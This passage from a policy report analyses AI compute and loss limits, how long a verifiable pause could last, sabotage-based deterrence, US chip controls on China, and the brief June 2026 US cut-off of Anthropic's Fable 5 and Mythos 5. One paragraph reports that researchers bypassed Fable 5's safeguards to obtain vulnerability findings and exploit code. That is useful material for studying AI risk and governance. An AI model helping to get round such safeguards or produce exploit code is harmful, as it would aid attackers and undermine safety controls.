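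A fixed compute cap works poorly if either of the first two explanations is right. If methods improved, a state that obeys a cap of 10^26 FLOP can have a far better model in late 2026 than expected when the cap was set. If OpenAI mainly used more compute, the leaders have moved further above the cap, and a state just under it is further behind than before. Under the second explanation, OpenAI itself also had latent capability, since its pretraining results barely improved for years while it accumulated the means for a sudden advance.

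Pachocki proposes common limits, based partly on loss, that developers would promise not to cross until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Such a limit would track what a model can do more closely than compute does, but it would still miss a good deal. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results on practice tasks. Mowshowitz notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart.

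Loss is also hard to compare between developers. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per piece regardless of ability. Anthropic's chief science officer replied to Pachocki by publishing Anthropic's own curve. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but lists three drawbacks to using it for a limit. In Lorica's summary, Anthropic warns that developers held to a pretraining limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. A state under a cap could do the same, and would end the pause closer to the next level than it began.

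A loss limit is also harder for governments to verify than a compute limit. Outsiders can estimate compute from electricity use and chip purchases, but they can learn a model's loss only by running the model or trusting its owner.

### How long a pause could last

A state's latent capability grows every month if it keeps adding chips, even under an agreement that both sides obey. *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, models a pause in which a follower six months behind would at first need 12 months to catch up in secret. After two years, it would need less than half that time.

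The next step in the model is to find when both governments would still choose to comply. The outcome is worth 2.5 to a country if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it breaks out secretly and nobody responds in time, and 1.0 if both race. A government that cheats and is caught ends up in the race. If the chance of being caught in time is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average, so keeping the pause is at least as good once p reaches about 32 per cent.

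Each country gains 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5 from the pause and will pay no more than that for monitoring. At the price the model assumes, spending 1.5 gives a 32 per cent chance of detection only if monitors have at least 6.89 months to work. The follower's catch-up time drops below 6.89 months at month 18.9, and from then on the pause is no longer worth the cost of monitoring to both sides.

Other assumptions change the date considerably. Halving the cost of monitoring keeps the pause supportable until month 31.8, while doubling it means the pause can't start. If compute doubles every three months instead of six, the date comes forward to month 10.9. The effect is the same if a government needs two months to restart its own programme after an alarm. An agreement is harder to reach between near-equals. A follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader could catch up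 in 4.4 months, which is too little time for the pause to be supportable even on the first day.

The agreement can also last longer if both countries commit to the same safety research and verify it, because this makes the pause safer and therefore more valuable, and makes cheating relatively less attractive. In the main example, this extends the agreement to month 25.5.

These figures are illustrative, because Gan chose the values, the costs and the follower's speed rather than estimating them from data. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss, although in the example the leader would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The trend is more reliable than the dates, because in every variant that leaves any warning time, that time shrinks as chips accumulate. Under the model's assumptions, freezing both countries' stocks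 of chips would keep the warning time from shrinking further, but it would also restrict ordinary businesses that use the chips.

In the model, the follower at first gets 81 per cent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader and the rest from its own research. Halving the rate at which ideas spread adds 2.9 months to the time the follower needs to catch up. Halving the growth of its research capacity, a rough stand-in for restricting its chips, adds 1.3 months. One of these changes might be harder to achieve than the other, but a leader that withholds chips and lets its methods leak may gain less time than it expects.

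### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Ordinary commerce builds most of what AI requires. Only a few countries have a commercial reason to enrich uranium, while banks, hospitals and shops everywhere pay for computing. A government that wants the option of training a frontier model can also have genuine economic reasons to encourage data centres. Narang's technical hedgers, states that develop a technology without facing an acute threat, would therefore be almost impossible to tell from countries with an industrial policy.

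Inspectors also have no AI equivalent of nuclear material to measure. A significant quantity of bomb material has to be kept somewhere, and accounts that don't balance are evidence of diversion. A training run uses electricity and leaves a file containing the model. Counting chips shows what a state could do with them, not what it has done. A thief can cross a possession threshold in the time it takes to copy the file, and the owner may never know. Theft is much less useful to a state in the long run if it has too few chips to use the model widely or train the next one.

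Hedging in AI is also a recurring expense because the most advanced systems keep improving. A state has to keep buying chips, or keep learning, as fast as the leaders do, and a poorer state may be able to afford that only briefly.

It is also unclear whom a nearly finished AI programme would deter. Fuhrmann's theory of latent deterrence depends on the fear of a weapon that could destroy cities. A government that threatened to train a model comparable to ones its rivals already have would frighten few of them. Latent capability in AI is more useful as insurance, because a state that can make its own models has less to fear from a supplier that cuts it off, though this would not discourage an attacker.

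### Why AI may be easier to watch

Large training runs are conspicuous. A site that uses 140 MW, as the 100,000 chips do, needs a substation, cooling equipment and a grid connection, all visible to satellites and electricity companies. A centrifuge plant uses far less power and can fit inside a mountain. Very few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them, so their sales records could show where most of the world's advanced compute is. Gas centrifuges have no such bottleneck, if Kemp is right that nearly every state could build a basic one domestically.

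Finke describes schemes that would go beyond monitoring, in which the members of an agreement collectively hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. No such system exists, and Finke's analysis assumes that members can't stop one another in this way.

A lower limit on training compute is harder to monitor. A secret month-long run at 10^26 FLOP needs a site that would be hard to hide, while one at 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's limit, needs 1,000 chips and about as much power as a large office building. Better training methods make monitoring harder still, because each halving of the compute needed for a given capability also halves the size of the data centre that inspectors have to find. A large site does not prove wrongdoing either, because many serve ordinary customers. Observation can therefore support a limit near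 the frontier better than a low one, as long as a few companies control the supply of chips.

### Deterrence by threat of sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposes another way to enforce a line. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to gain lasting dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They would start with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, could attack data centres physically. Each state, knowing this, would hold back. The paper argues that the great powers are already in roughly this position. It recommends making the position more stable by clarifying what provokes an attack and building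 data centres away from cities. It also recommends keeping chips and weights out of the hands of terrorists.

The doctrine should somewhat reassure a state just below the line, since the threat is aimed at bids for dominance and such a state is behind the leaders. But rivals would have to judge its intentions from the outside, and if a run takes 33 days, as in the breakout calculation, a government that waits for proof may act too late. It therefore has a reason to strike the data centre before a training run begins. Latent capability would then be the target, as it was in Iran.

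Sabotage would also hurt excluded states more than others. An attack would destroy chips, buildings and power equipment, but copies of the weights stored elsewhere would survive, as would the researchers' skills. Chips are the hardest of these losses for a denied state to replace, whereas an American company could order more. A middle-sized state would also be exposed to sabotage without being able to credibly threaten American data centres in return.

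Such a state could spread its chips over many sites, hide them, rent compute in a protector's country or open its data centres to inspection. It would probably trust inspection least, because inspection did not protect Iran's plants. A threat of sabotage could still persuade a state to stay openly below an agreed limit, but only if it believed its rivals' promise to leave it alone if it did.

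## China under American chip controls

The United States has restricted China's supply of advanced AI chips since October 2022. China has responded by trying to build the whole supply chain itself, from chipmaking machines to finished models, so its progress is the main evidence on whether the exclusion argument applies to AI.

### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers the controls. They have become stricter overall, but the US government has reversed itself several times on what Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, may sell to China.

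| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | BIS restricts sales to China of advanced AI chips and the tools to make them |
| October 2023 | It adds weaker chips that Nvidia had designed to stay just under the limits |
| December 2024 | It adds high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20, Nvidia's newest chip for China |
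| May 2025 | It announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| Summer 2025 | It allows sales of the H20 again |
| January 2026 | It begins to license the more powerful H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | It restricts Chinese companies' use of American chips in other countries |

In December 2025 the administration abandoned its policy of presuming that BIS would refuse every application, according to Tech Policy Press, and the H200 decision replaced that policy. BIS capped the volume and required independent testing in the United States. The Chinese government then limited the trade too. It approved purchases by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but by November 2026 it was withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and Nvidia had stopped shipping the chips.

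The November rule deals with Chinese companies that rent chips abroad, for example in Malaysian data centres. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), it followed leaks about Megaspeed, a Singapore firm under investigation for supplying American compute to Chinese customers. Sellers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of compute, and data centres already above that limit have 90 days to get one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks buyers there might pass them on.

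The limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100s, which would need about six weeks for a training run of 10^24 FLOP. Small projects can therefore continue, but a Chinese company can no longer train a frontier model abroad without American permission.

### What Huawei and its suppliers can make

Huawei designs more AI chips than any other Chinese company. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. In their full report for Epoch AI, they estimate that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips, up from 800,000 in 2025, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its newest performs about half as many calculations a second as the H100, which Nvidia released in 2022. Huawei's 2026 output would equal 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia's would equal 23 million.

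Memory holds Huawei back most. An AI chip needs high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. Only 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will use Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. About 510,000 will use foreign memory that Chinese firms stockpiled before the ban or smuggled in after it, and the remaining half will use slower memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028. Even on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory makers, its output in 2030 would be at most 18 per cent of what Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

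China can make the processors in much larger numbers. They come mainly from SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, which uses older Dutch lithography machines to print circuits on silicon. Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) judge in *The Lithography Loophole* that China's several hundred such machines can print millions of high-end processors in 2026. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated that 20,000 silicon wafers a month would be enough for millions of Huawei's processors, and that SMIC would have three times that much advanced capacity this year.

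SMIC's chips lag in quality because it has never been able to buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The Dutch government has kept those machines out of China since 2019 at American urging. SMIC's transistors are about half as densely packed as those in Nvidia's new chips, and Epoch AI expects that gap to last until 2030. Chinese scientists have reportedly built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine from parts of old Dutch ones, but it is far from ready for factory use.

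Huawei hopes to get round the problem by stacking one layer of processor circuitry on another, which fits more transistors into the same area. It is using the technique in phone chips this year but does not plan to use it in AI chips until 2030, partly because larger chips are more likely to contain defects. If 70 per cent of phone-sized processors work, the same rate of defects per square millimetre would leave only 12 per cent of the largest AI processors working. A two-layer stack works only if both layers do, so about half of the phone stacks would work but only about 1 per cent of the large ones. American rules do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers, which probably influenced Huawei's decision to use stacking. Besi, a Dutch company that is the leading maker of one type of these machines, made 45 per cent of its sales in China by late 2025. Huawei's plan for independence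 therefore depends partly on imports that suppliers could still cut off.

Software is another weakness. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI thinks the software could improve as more Chinese developers use the chips and report problems. Soviet computer makers lacked such customers.

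### Chinese models and the chips behind them

Chinese models are much closer to the frontier than Chinese chips. Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, rate China and a group of advanced democracies as level on AI models, though the democracies dominate semiconductors and cloud computing. In the newsletter *AI*, the commentator Parekh (2026) puts the American lead at three to six months and expects it to grow to nine. Chinese developers release many of their models with open weights, which anyone can download. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models went from under 2 per cent of traffic in late 2024 to about 61 per cent of usage among the top models in 2026, according to an article in Lawfare. That figure reflects low prices as well as quality.

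The *Lawfare* article concludes that denial may have weakened the American lead by forcing China to build a cheaper, self-sufficient set of technologies. But Chinese developers have not been self-sufficient. Chips rented abroad supplied about 30 per cent of their AI compute before the November rule, by one analyst's estimate. They also obtained smuggled chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At 1.4 kilowatts a chip, that would be about a million H100s, more than Huawei's output for 2026.

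Nanos and colleagues base part of their case on trade statistics. The value of servers that China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value that Taiwan records exporting to China. Some of the gap has an innocent explanation, because China counts goods by where they were made, and some of the servers were legal to sell. But the high prices per server suggest that many contained AI chips.

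Chinese developers have also trained models on the outputs of American ones. Their success is therefore better evidence of leaks in the controls than of substitutes for American chips. Bloomfield and Gordon (2026), in *Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them*, similarly credit American chips with helping Chinese developers catch up. They also argue that the controls reduce American companies' incentive to invest while only partly denying China the technology.

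### The evidence that controls sped up self-reliance

The strongest evidence is the change in what Chinese companies buy. Chinese officials had spent decades pressing companies to buy Chinese chips, but most preferred better foreign ones. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that fear of losing foreign supplies changed this. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools had 10 to 15 per cent of their home market before the controls, 25 per cent in 2024 and 35 per cent in 2025. Their share reached 40 per cent for machines that etch circuits or deposit thin films. CSIS also cites a forecast that Chinese companies will supply half of China's AI chips in 2026.

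The forecast for AI chips is weaker evidence than it looks, because a ban on foreign chips raises the domestic share even if domestic output stays the same. If a country buys 80 foreign chips and 20 of its own, and a ban cuts the foreign ones to 20, the domestic share rises from 20% to 50%. Some of the rise does reflect higher output, since Huawei's has nearly doubled in a year. The figures for tools are more persuasive because Chinese toolmakers gained share in a growing market while foreign competitors were mostly free to sell in China and still sold heavily there.

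According to trade data, the controls redirected some of China's purchases. *The unintended effects of U.S. export controls on the semiconductor supply chain* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a study for the European Commission, matched the dates of American measures to monthly exports. American chip exports fell significantly, while exports of chipmaking equipment from the European Union, Japan and Singapore rose. This is good evidence that a government acting alone cannot keep a technology from a buyer, as Gheorghe's theory of competing sellers predicts. But China was changing suppliers, which may even have reduced the pressure on it to make its own machines.

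### The evidence that controls bind

The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party finds that China still depends on Western supply for almost every step. It reports that China spent $38 billion with the main foreign makers of chipmaking tools in 2024, and that its share of the Dutch company ASML's sales of older lithography machines rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 70 per cent in 2024. The committee concludes that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported tools and memory, rented chips, and capabilities taken from American models.

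The committee was arguing for stricter laws, and some of its numbers look low. It cites American officials who thought Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips in 2025, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. But the committee and Epoch AI agree on where China is weak, and China would be unlikely to spend so heavily on foreign tools if its own were good enough.

In November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the new American rule "sets everyone back in China" and could make a future model take longer (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its data centre target. Banks paused a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips in Malaysia that ByteDance was going to use. SMIC was already running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips.

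These warnings are fairly credible because they concern the companies' own plans and could lower their share prices. They also came within days of the rule, before anyone had time to adjust. The same report predicts that the rule will make home-grown chips more urgent for Chinese firms. The two bodies of evidence are compatible because denial can increase the effort to replace a technology while reducing its supply for several years.

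### Two American policies and two rates of Chinese growth

Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimates how much compute the United States and China would have under two American policies. Under a bargaining approach, Chinese companies could rent American chips through large American cloud providers. Under strict enforcement, the United States would stop smuggling and unregulated renting and withdraw the H200 licences. The table gives the compute installed in the United States as a multiple of what Chinese companies could use.

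| American policy | Lead in 2027 | Lead in 2030, slow Chinese output | Lead in 2030, fast Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement doubles the lead in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. After that, the result depends on how quickly China can increase its own production. This is the second premise of the exclusion argument, that a state can build what suppliers withhold at a price it will pay. China already meets the premise in a weak sense, because Huawei makes usable AI chips, but the stronger sense that matters here is whether China can make millions of good chips a year while the best ones keep improving.

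An advocate of looser rules would say that strict enforcement makes Chinese output grow fast. If so, the United States would have a fivefold lead in 2030 whether it enforced the rules strictly or bargained, because Chinese output would grow slowly under bargaining. Strict enforcement would give the United States a bigger lead before 2030 but leave China with a stronger industry afterwards. If Chinese output would grow at the same speed under either policy, strict enforcement would leave the United States further ahead in 2030 as well. On these figures, strict enforcement produces a smaller lead in 2030 than bargaining only if it speeds up Chinese production by more than the difference between the slow and fast cases.

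Epoch AI's estimates suggest that slow growth is more likely at least until 2028. China has the skilled people and huge home market that helped other states denied a technology to succeed, but it needs a very large number of chips, and chip technology is changing quickly. Fast growth would require Chinese memory makers to expand roughly as planned. CXMT, the largest of them, is likely to devote 100,000 wafers a month to high-bandwidth memory in 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025.

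The value of the temporary lead depends on what AI can do in those years. Some American companies and officials expect that AI systems will soon design their own successors with little human help. If the first country to build such systems gains a lasting advantage, a twelvefold lead in 2027 could matter more than anything that happens in 2030. If progress stays gradual, China would have time to complete its own chip industry, and the United States would have lost the influence that came with selling to China. Rhodium Group thinks the most likely outcome is a path between the two policies, in which American rules stay inconsistent while China keeps working towards self-reliance.

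### Chip independence before 2022

China wanted to make its own chips well before the American controls of October 2022. In 2014 and 2015 the government launched a programme to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips from home by the end of 2025. The programme has received an estimated $150 billion of public money, and China reached about 30 per cent. The United States had also barred Intel processors from Chinese supercomputers in 2015 and cut Huawei off from American technology in 2019. A comparison of China before and after the 2022 controls therefore starts from a country that was already pursuing self-sufficiency and facing some American restrictions.

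Analysts disagree about how much of the later effort would have happened without the controls. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* argues that China's leaders identified advanced chips as a strategic weakness more than a decade ago and have pursued both imports and domestic production since. An article in *American Affairs* replies that this overlooks China's chip factories, which had to compete with the best in the world and would otherwise have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. Both can be right, because the state already had the goal, as Brazil and India did with nuclear fuel, and the controls gave Chinese companies a reason to pursue it too.

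The effect of the October 2022 controls on Chinese chip designers is hard to measure because ChatGPT appeared about seven weeks later and set off a worldwide rush for AI chips. The designers would have found more customers even without a ban. The comparison of Chinese firms after the 2007 export rule is better evidence that denial stimulates research because it had a control group, but nobody has yet done a similar comparison for AI chips.

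When the United States reopened sales, Beijing held back 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong even though China was short of compute. Those chips have about two-thirds as much computing power as everything Huawei will make in 2026. Four years of controls may have convinced Chinese officials that they could not rely on American chips, which would support the exclusion argument. Or they may have always planned to stop importing once Chinese chips were adequate for many uses, in which case selling more would not have kept China dependent for long. In either case, the United States can't restore that dependence just by lifting its controls.

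### Racing, not hedging

China is trying to reach the AI frontier as soon as it can, so it is not hedging. In April 2025 Xi Jinping called for AI hardware and software that China completely controls, and Institut Montaigne's *China Trends 24* lists published targets for 2026 to 2030 that include breakthroughs in the most advanced chips. Chinese developers are training models as close to the frontier as their chips allow. No treaty puts China in a class of states barred from having frontier models, so it would not avoid any penalty by stopping short. The third premise of the exclusion argument, that a denied state stops below the threshold, does not currently apply to China.

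The closest Chinese parallel is in chip design. BIS has let foreign factories make chips for unapproved Chinese designers if the chips had fewer than 30 billion transistors, or if they had no high-bandwidth memory and stayed under other transistor limits. The House committee warned that designers could stay just under a limit and still get powerful AI chips, and the November rule narrowed these routes, according to Morrison Foerster. But designers who stay under a limit are trying to keep a supplier, and would exceed it if they could make the chips at home.

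Hedging could become possible if governments agreed to limit frontier AI. Chinese factories, chips and researchers would then be latent capability, and the size of that industry would largely determine China's breakout time. Other members could punish a violation by cutting off chip supplies if China still depended on imports. If it could make its own chips, they would have to rely on inspection and on China's continued interest in the agreement.

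### China's own export controls

China has also started to restrict its own exports. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). The draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not foreigners' use of them through websites or apps. It exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) reports that exporters must register in advance until a final list takes effect.

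The ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable and that the draft is partly meant to prevent misuse. The draft is still in tension with China's campaign at the United Nations against undue restrictions on peaceful technology. Under the draft, a foreign government could keep using Chinese models it had already downloaded, but a Chinese company might need Beijing's permission to install a restricted model or build a computing cluster in that country.

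## States cut off from American frontier models

The United States designed its chip controls mainly to target China. In June 2026 it also cut off people in every other country, this time from finished AI models. The cut-off lasted only eighteen days, but it is an unusually good test of whether denial makes states want a capability of their own, because South Korea, India and the EU had done nothing to provoke it.

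### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of vetted organisations that use it to find software weaknesses before attackers do.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone, Americans included. Its older models kept working.

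Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could write the same code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. If it is right, the order did not deny foreigners any dangerous capability that the reported technique could have given them, though Mythos 5 itself could do far more.

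The order was legally novel, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department cited its power over emerging technologies and a rule about military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, yet it applied the order to every foreigner. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had concluded in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. A customer with employees in Canada sued.

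On 26 June the department let some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). The department lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026).

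Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that the administration used export controls because they were the quickest way to address a domestic cybersecurity worry, and that it never seriously considered the effect on allies. Americans lost the models too, which gave the administration a domestic reason to settle quickly, but that may not be true next time. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* tells developers to consider whether they need controls to establish their users' nationality. With such checks in place, a later order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans, and it might last much longer.

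### The three-tier rule of 2025

The June order was denial without exclusion because it put no state into a lasting class. The Biden administration had come much closer to exclusion in January 2025 with its AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, South Korea and ten members of the European Union, could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia, Iran and other states under American arms embargoes could buy none. All other countries were in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and the other 17 EU members.

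A middle-tier country could import computing power equal to roughly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips between 2025 and 2027. Buyers that met American security standards could import more, up to ceilings that officials set to keep them behind the frontier. If 50,000 H100s ran at 35 per cent of their maximum speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 66 days and one of 10^27 would take almost two years. A middle-tier country could therefore have matched the leaders of early 2025, but it would then have fallen steadily behind.

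Mayer Brown points out that the rule covered chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models, but not access to those models. A company in Delhi could have kept using them over the internet. The June order cut off that use but did not cover chips.

The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, objecting that it would hold back American innovation and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Since the rule never took effect, nobody knows whether middle-tier countries would have started their own programmes or bought from China.

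### What governments had already planned

Sovereign AI is a government's effort to have AI models, data centres or chips that no foreign state can switch off. Many people use the term more loosely. Chatham House, for example, defines it as a country's ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its national interests, which a government could achieve to some extent with American models.

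Such programmes were common before June, and several were large.

| Government | Commitments before the cut-off |
|---|---|
| South Korea | A competition to build a national model, from 2025; about 13,000 advanced chips for 1.46 trillion won |
| India | The IndiaAI Mission of 2024, with about 104 billion rupees for shared chips and Indian models |
| Japan | A 2024 plan for 10 trillion yen of support for chips and AI by fiscal 2030 |
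| European Union | A 2025 plan for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 chips |
| United Arab Emirates | A one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi with American partners, announced in May 2025 |
| Saudi Arabia | Humain, a state-owned AI company, launched in May 2025 |

The resentment was older too. In a Bloomberg article last updated on the morning of 12 June, Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) surveyed government strategies on three continents and found governments already determined not to let Washington and Beijing dictate the future alone. They also reported that Canada, the European Union and Japan were seeking access to Mythos, whose first version had alarmed governments in April because of what attackers might do with it.

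### Money, machines and speeches after June

South Korea has made the clearest change in spending and hardware. Its first response was cautious, and on 15 June the science ministry was still confirming the facts, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*. Three days later, with the models still unavailable, it signed an agreement with Anthropic to cooperate on AI safety and cybersecurity (OraCore's *South Korea and Anthropic deepen AI safety ties*).

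In October the ministry announced a frontier AI project for 2027, described in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026). The state would invest 4.7 trillion won in return for shares, with 3.9 trillion going to 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin processors and 0.8 trillion to training data, and companies would have to match that investment. Under the older competition, each of two finalists was to get only 1,000 processors. In November President Lee Jae Myung said the government would also spend 21.3 trillion won on AI, chips and AI data centres, nearly twice the 2026 amount (Stan, 2026, *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’*). On 2 December parliament passed an overall budget slightly larger than the government had proposed (The Korea Times, 2026, *National Assembly passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*).

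The vice minister in charge, Ryu Je-myung, gave a reason other than the cut-off for the larger effort. He said that competition had entered a new phase with the preview of Mythos in April, and that the companies in the national competition thought they could not compete at the frontier without pooling resources. South Korea's AI budget had also nearly tripled for 2026, to 9.9 trillion won, according to MLex's *South Korea sets record AI budget, accelerates AI foundation-model development*, and a boom in chip exports had raised government revenue, which made the effort easier to fund. The case for a larger effort predated the cut-off, though the cut-off probably made the project easier to defend in public, and the ministry cites national security among its aims.

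The project is also modest by the standards of the leaders. Even if each new processor were as fast as ten H100s, 10,000 of them would need about 330 days for a single training run of 10^27 FLOP. Ryu's stated goal of competing with the leading Chinese open models suggests that the ministry knows this.

In other countries the visible reactions were mostly speeches and proposals. ChinaTechNews' *Tech experts pitch for Sovereign AI as US blocks access* (2026) reports that Indian technology leaders called the order a wake-up call, although it had not yet directly affected Indian users. The Next Web's *Anthropic curbs make the case for sovereign AI, Upstage chief says* mentions a debate in India over a national AI fund, a European push around the French developer Mistral with support from banks, and a British coalition to build a sovereign model. It also notes that Upstage, the Korean company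 whose chief argued for sovereign AI, stands to gain from government contracts. The Japanese and Gulf commitments in the table all predate the order, so they are part of the baseline.

Stanford University and the Carnegie Endowment held a workshop on 17 June, during the cut-off. Its memo, Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, says that many sovereign AI projects lack clear funding and technical expertise. It also reports that foreigners were more worried about the American "kill switch" than about what Fable could do.

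The evidence that denial makes a state want its own capability more, the first premise of the exclusion argument, is therefore weaker than the June headlines suggest. The denial lasted only eighteen days, and budgets take longer than six months to change. The premise can be judged more fairly once India and the European Union have settled their budgets for 2027 and 2028.

### Carnegie's four futures

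Independence at the frontier may cost far more than any of these plans. Leicht estimates that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years (Reed), more than 140 times South Korea's planned shareholding. Brookings concluded in February 2026 that almost no country could control all the minerals, energy, chips, data and models that AI requires, and recommended spreading dependence among several partners.

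In *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues argue that what a middle power should do depends on the speed of progress at the frontier and the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or cheap alternatives. Combining these variables gives four futures, including Chokepoint World, in which progress is fast and the gap is large.

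| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| **Slow progress** | Adopt for Advantage | Tiered Access |
| **Fast progress** | Transform or Die | Chokepoint World |

In Chokepoint World, one or a few companies build systems that others cannot easily copy, and American security agencies restrict them more and more tightly. The article describes early signs of this in June. Its main advice is to hold something the leading country needs, such as a position in the chip supply chain, because this helps in almost every future, and most in the dangerous ones.

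South Korea already has such a position, since its companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The Korea Times' *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (2026) reported that experts advised using it. But this advantage did not spare the country in June. The memory makers Samsung and SK hynix were on a list of Korean organisations due to get Mythos, and foreign partners were still waiting for access when American partners had regained it. Leverage works when officials consider how the other side will respond, and if Leicht is right, nobody in Washington did.

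ASML's monopoly on the most advanced lithography machines fits the advice less well. The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that this monopoly gave almost no leverage in talks over export controls and attracted more American pressure, because the United States could retaliate in defence, finance and trade. The Dutch refusal to allow exports of those machines to China is consistent with this account. A supporter of the advice can reply that no group of countries has yet tried using several such assets together. The Stanford memo adds that a state may be able to use its leverage only once, because its customers will then look for other suppliers.

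### Chinese open-weight models

A government can also download a Chinese open-weight model, which avoids both the cost of building its own and the risk of buying an American one. Chinese models are now close enough to the frontier for many purposes, and nobody in Washington or Beijing can switch off a copy that runs on a country's own machines.

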